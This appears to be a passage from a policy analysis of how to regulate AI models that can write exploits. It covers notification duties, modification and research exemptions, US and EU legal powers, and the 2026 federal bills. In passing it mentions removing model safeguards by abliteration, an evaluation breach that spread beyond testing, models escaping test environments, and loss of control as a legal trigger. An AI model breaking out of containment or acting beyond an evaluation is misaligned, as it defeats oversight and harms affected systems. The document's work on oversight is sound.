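Under an indicative rule in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP. A project that used 10^23 FLOP to teach the model to write exploits would fall far below it, at about 0.3 per cent of the original compute. The rule spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for ordinary work, which is a good reason to use it for general duties, but it is a poor guide to hacking ability.

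A retest duty suits a developer such as Z.ai that upgrades its own model, and the update clause for Tern already provides one. For everyone else, a notification law could make the duty depend on what the change added:

> *Modification clause.* A person who trains a model further, combines models or builds a harness has a developer's duties for the result if it has a listed ability that the original lacked. If the change was meant to improve coding or hacking, the person must run the screening test before releasing the result, and must also run the full test before release if the result passes the screening test. Removing safeguards does not by itself create a new duty.

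Under this clause, someone who removes a covered model's safeguards by abliteration doesn't have to file a new notice, because the original notice was already based on the model without them. A company that adapts a model to summarise medical records doesn't have to test it for hacking, but a start-up that combines two weak models into a capable intrusion tool has to test the result. The same duty applies to the maker of a general coding harness that lifts a weaker model over the threshold, which closes a gap left by the "specially designed" wording in the definition.

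The words "meant to improve" make the modifier's purpose matter again, but only for determining who must run a screening test. A modified model that can hack still falls in the category if the modifier lies about their purpose. But a modifier who honestly had another purpose doesn't have to run the test, so they may never learn that the model can hack.

### Small developers and researchers

Requiring the full test for every fine-tuned model would be expensive. Fifty-nine runs of The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 cost about $2,700 in tokens. If 500 people fine-tuned that model in a month and each had to run the full test, they would spend about $1.4 million in total, mostly to confirm that a small change had made no difference. They would also need an isolated network, which few students have. The screening test avoids most of this expense.

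Small developers should have less work to do than large ones, but they should still have to notify. Exempting them would be simpler, but a large company could then release a model through a small subsidiary. California blocks the most obvious version of this by counting a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. An exemption would still cover an independent start-up whose small model is very good at exploits.

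An exemption for universities raises a similar problem, because companies fund university laboratories and professors start companies. Security researchers are even harder to define by status, since many have no employer or qualification that proves what they do. Open-source developers have a strong claim to lighter treatment because their work lets others inspect and improve models, but an exemption for open weights would leave irreversible releases uncovered. The EU's exemptions for open-source models don't extend to those with systemic risk.

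The law could instead exempt research for as long as the model stays inside the project:

> *Research clause.* A person who modifies any model, covered or not, for research need not give notice as long as only named members of the project can use the modified model and the project follows the containment rules. The exemption ends 30 days before the person publishes the weights or gives access to anyone outside the project.

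Suppose a doctoral student fine-tunes an open model to study how it learns to write exploits, and the model passes the official test in March. She can keep working on it with two colleagues without filing anything. If she wants to publish the weights with her paper on September 1, she must give notice by August 2. She can publish the paper itself at any time, although other researchers may find it harder to check her results without the weights.

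A criminal group could call itself a research project, but it would probably not have filed a notice under any version of the law. The more serious loophole is that an organization could deploy a model internally and call the deployment a research project with 3,000 named members. A limit of perhaps twenty people per project would close this loophole, though some large academic collaborations would then have to file a one-page notice.

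## Decide what the government may do with a notice

An authority that receives a notice like the one for Tern could simply file it. It could also ask questions, test the model, warn defenders, set conditions for the release, or delay or block the release. A stronger power can prevent more harm, but it needs a firmer legal basis, and officials can do more damage by misusing it.

| Power | What it can achieve | What the law should require |
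|---|---|---|
| File the notice | A record for investigators if something goes wrong | Secure storage |
| Ask questions | Missing facts about tests and safeguards | Deadlines that don't extend the wait |
| Test the model | A check on the developer's results | Containment, and limits on how officials use the results |
| Warn defenders | Time to patch and prepare | No details of unpatched flaws |
| Impose conditions | Narrower access, such as identity checks | Written reasons and an appeal |
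| Delay the release | More time for repairs | An end date, and evidence that the extra time will help |
| Block the release | No public access at all | A court order, or very fast court review |

The government can file a notice, ask questions, run tests and issue warnings without changing the release date, so these actions fit a law that requires only notice. Warnings are probably the most useful of these, but they are easy to get wrong. Attackers would learn little if the government advised hospitals to install each browser update within two days during April. But if a warning named an unreleased model and the software it can break into, they would learn which model to steal and which software to search for flaws.

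### When notification becomes preclearance

In law, a duty to agree on conditions with the authority before release is preclearance, even if the authority never refuses anyone. A fixed 30-day wait is not preclearance, because it ends without anyone's consent. A power to seek an order against one model is not preclearance either, as long as the release stays lawful until the government proves its case.

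In practice, a developer may wait for approval that no law requires. In May, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to pass a security review of their models to be eligible for government contracts, CNA reported. A company could still legally release a model that failed, but it would lose its federal customers. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes another route under Executive Order 14409, in which officials and a developer keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely without anyone formally refusing its release.

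Vague standards make this worse, because a company that doesn't know which safety practices will satisfy the government can only ask for permission. The Foundation for American Innovation post argues that in June even the administration didn't seem to know which practices would.

An authority could measure the drift toward licensing by counting the developers that released a model at the end of the waiting period without having heard from the authority, and publishing the number. If no developer had done so in two years, developers would evidently be treating the notice as a licence application.

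### What existing American law supports

Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Commerce Department's unfinished rule relied on a section of the Act that lets the government collect information about the country's industrial base. The government can use that section to ask about models, though critics thought requiring regular reports on AI training stretched it. The section doesn't authorise a waiting period or a ban on release, and Congress has to renew it periodically.

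Export-control law is stronger because it exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions under it from ordinary court review. But it covers less, because it gives the department no general power over a release from one American to another. Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans in June if it had had better identity checks.

A binding duty to notify and wait would probably need a statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency could decide a question of great economic and political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by two AI safety researchers, concludes that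 Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could approve or refuse AI models, though emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency.

Mark and Scher worry that agencies make rules too slowly for AI. This is another reason for the statute itself to set the waiting period and the basic contents of the notice, though a statute doesn't remove every delay.

### Is releasing a model speech?

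Developers could argue that the First Amendment protects a model as speech. Their best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), about a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel held that source code is speech and that the export licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the court never reheard it. The opinion is therefore not binding, although another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

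Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because people can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A law triggered by working exploits also targets what a model does. The First Amendment objection is stronger for a researcher who publishes weights alongside a paper. It is also stronger for users, since Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect text that people create with a model.

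If a court treated a release as speech, even a 30-day wait could count as a prior restraint. The government rarely wins such cases. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Court allowed licensing only if the censor bears the burden of proof, any restraint before a court ruling is brief, and the court rules promptly. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept the licensing of models under this more lenient approach. A notification duty should be easier to defend, because it applies to every covered model regardless of its message and the wait ends automatically.

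### Compelled disclosure and trade secrets

A notice also forces a company to make statements. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) lets the government require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising, but courts are less tolerant of rules that make a company give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

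Most of Tern's notice is factual, such as dates, test results and the number of users. The "doubts" entry, where the company gives the strongest reasons to distrust the test, is closer to opinion. A drafter could reduce the risk by asking instead for known faults in the test and any results that conflict with the main one. Keeping the notice confidential also helps, because the company doesn't have to criticise its own product in public.

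In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed pesticide data it had promised by law to keep secret. The government owed nothing for data that a company submitted knowing they might be disclosed. The statute should therefore state exactly who may see a notice, because Congress might have to compensate companies if it later decided to publish old notices.

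Mark and Scher see little danger from due-process claims, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and from when. In a notification law, that could be the right to release the model 30 days after filing unless a court orders otherwise:

> *Powers clause.* The authority may question the developer, test the model and warn defenders, but none of these steps extends the 30-day wait. To delay or restrict a release, it must ask a federal court for an order and show that the release is likely to cause serious harm that milder measures would not prevent. A judge may grant a temporary order of up to 14 days while the court considers the case. An official who uses any other law to restrict a model named in a notice must identify that law and give written reasons.

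Judges know little about exploits, and some of the evidence may be secret. The government would have to prepare its case within weeks and provide a technical expert whom the judge could question in private. If officials lost a case they should have won, they could return to court with better evidence when the model is a hosted service, but they could not undo an open release. That is another reason for a longer wait before open releases.

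### The federal proposals of 2026

The main proposals in Congress give the government more power than this clause in some respects and less in others. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the draft's audits and its three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and introduced the rules on catastrophic risk separately in July as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

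The shutdown bill is Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate draft has no published text, and its terms come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests or reviews | What lets the government stop a model | Who decides | Effect on state laws |
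|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers of the most powerful models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Licensed auditors, every six months | Press accounts describe fines but no power to block | Commerce Department oversees | Three-year freeze on laws about development |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Auditors for large developers; licensed verifiers for the largest | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | Overrides duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
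| Senate draft | The most advanced models | In dispute | A finding that the model is unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Hosted systems that needed over $100 million of computing, at companies earning $500 million from them | Nobody before release; officials verify a shutdown | An incident that has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | No preemption clause |
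| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from companies with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Developers and registered evaluators | A near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents |

The coverage figures for Anthropic's draft come from the company's June framework, which the draft puts into legal form, according to Baker Botts. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

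Tern's notice alone would not meet any of these triggers. It reports one working exploit in a test, which doesn't establish a near-term risk of a billion dollars in damage. The Kill Switch Act requires an incident outside structured testing, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It is unclear whether the July breach of Hugging Face would qualify, since it began in an evaluation but spread beyond it. The Senate draft might not cover hacking at all, since Senator Ted Cruz, one of its negotiators, said the talks concerned biological or nuclear threats.

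The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is better suited to offensive AI than California's. It includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, so an attack could count even if people directed it. But the bill doesn't define a cyber weapon, and the damage must still come from a single incident.

### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The Commerce Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, before any technical assessment. If the Secretary served one on Tern's developer on April 6, 2027, the company would have until April 16 to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. If the company applied on the last day, a decision would be due by May 16. The provisional order would expire by May 21. If the Secretary replaced it with a final order on May 17, that order would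 last until August 15, and the Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time with new findings.

Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order until the final order replaced it. The company might therefore wait about six weeks for a judge to look at the evidence. If a court considered the release speech, *Freedman* would make that delay hard to defend. Anthropic's draft avoids the problem by requiring a judge's order first, but this is slower in an emergency.

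The bill is meant to prevent another Fable 5 by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could give a different reason, such as keeping a hacking tool from a foreign intelligence service, and use export law again. Anthropic's draft is stricter and would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The powers clause above falls between the two, since it lets an official use other laws but requires the official to name them.

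### Where the bills stood in December

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might advance it without him. Her November 19 outline would leave more protective state laws in force, but she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

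State preemption is the most contested part. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against state laws.

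Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every member voted, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

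### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act already lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can require access through a programming interface or to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

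None of these powers amounts to preclearance or requires a billion dollars in predicted damage. A European official who received worrying cyber results could start by asking questions or testing the model, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would require a finding of imminent catastrophe. The main weakness of the European system is still the late deadline for those results.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

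### Regulate the developer instead?

A legislature could avoid much of the argument about thresholds by regulating the developer. It would choose companies by size or spending, require each to write a safety framework, and send auditors to check whether the company follows it. Dean Ball, the critic of de facto licensing, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

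The FRONTIER Act does much of this. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a framework and have its compliance audited every year. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed verifier. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, can see unredacted records at any time, and must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

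This approach has advantages for offensive AI. An auditor can examine a company's test environments before a model escapes from one, while a notice about a model's ability may arrive too late or not mention containment. The auditor can also see internal use, weak security and the combined effect of many small upgrades. A company can't avoid the audit by splitting one powerful model into two that each score just below a threshold. Spending is also much easier to verify than a model's ability to hack.

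An audit of a company's own framework can be only as demanding as that framework. Anthropic's scaling policy, for example, had no cyber threshold for an auditor to check. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements, which would help if they included offensive cyber capability. The verifiers it licenses would have to be independent of the industry, and Congress's auditors would report on that independence every year. Even so, a verifier may depend on one client for most of its income, because few companies are large enough to need a verifier.

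A start-up that spends $40 million on a model that is very good at exploits would also escape, because it would fall below both spending tiers and probably below 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so it couldn't cover such a company.

A yearly audit doesn't tell defenders that a particular model will be available next month. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a similar point about the FRONTIER Act's incident reports. Three of the Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm, so the government would learn a great deal from the reports, but it could act only on very large dangers.

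A law can use both approaches. Auditors would review containment, security and testing practices at the largest companies year-round, and a capability trigger would require any developer to give notice when a particular model reaches the threshold. The auditors could also check whether a company had run its tests on time, which would save the authority some work. This would duplicate some work for perhaps a dozen large companies, which can afford it.

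### Penalties, audits and whistleblowers

To deter a violation, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the cost of obeying the law. Waiting 30 days would cost the company in the earlier example $20 million. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day could reach $30 million over the same period. If the company thought it had a 50 per cent chance of being caught, it would expect to pay $15 million and might take the risk. Complying would be cheaper only if it put that chance above two-thirds.

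The authority can raise either the penalty or the chance of detection. Violating a FRONTIER Act emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison. The Kill Switch Act's maximum for disobeying an order is $20 million a day. Fines this large are appropriate for a company that ignores an order to shut down a dangerous model, but they would be excessive for a small developer that files two days late. The Kill Switch Act excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery. A notification law should treat mistakes in a form the same way, but it should not excuse a failure to file the notice.

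Who imposes the penalty also matters. The Kill Switch Act lets the Homeland Security Secretary impose it after a hearing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury, and an AI developer might make a similar claim. The FRONTIER Act has the Attorney General sue in federal court for breaches of an emergency order, which is slower but less open to that challenge.

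Audits are more likely to detect violations if they compare records kept by different people. An auditor could match the access logs for a new model with the register of official tests. If 200 employees started using the model on March 8 and the first test took place on March 20, the company missed its test date. An employee might report this before an auditor finds it. The June draft protected whistleblowers, as Anthropic's draft does, but the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such protection. A notification law should let employees report directly to the authority, even when they disclose confidential information, and should forbid retaliation against them.

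### Appeals, staff and secure rooms

A developer may think the authority has wrongly classified its model as covered. An appeal that takes three months is almost useless when the wait lasts 30 days, so the authority should reconsider a classification within ten days, using staff who didn't make the first decision. A court should be able to review the result. The developer should file the notice in the meantime, because a late notice would leave defenders with less time. A successful appeal can still cancel the wait.

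What happens when the government doesn't answer should also depend on what is at stake. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of a shutdown order, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. That rule makes sense after a disaster, but in a dispute over classification before any harm has occurred, the government's failure to answer in time should favour the developer.

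The authority will need enough staff to do this work. Suppose 24 notices arrive in a year and checking each one takes three specialists a full month. The authority would need six specialists if the notices came evenly, but 15 if five arrived in the same month. It would also need lawyers, isolated test networks, secure computers for the sealed annexes and enough staff with security clearance to talk to the intelligence agencies. If it can't hire enough specialists for the busiest month, it should test the models with the widest planned release first and accept the developers' own test results for the others.

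Congress has considered creating such an office since at least 2024, when the Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for Commerce's existing testing centre from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is ten times the centre's reported budget, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. A drafter should therefore make the notification duty workable for a small authority, with deadlines that release the developer if officials fall behind.
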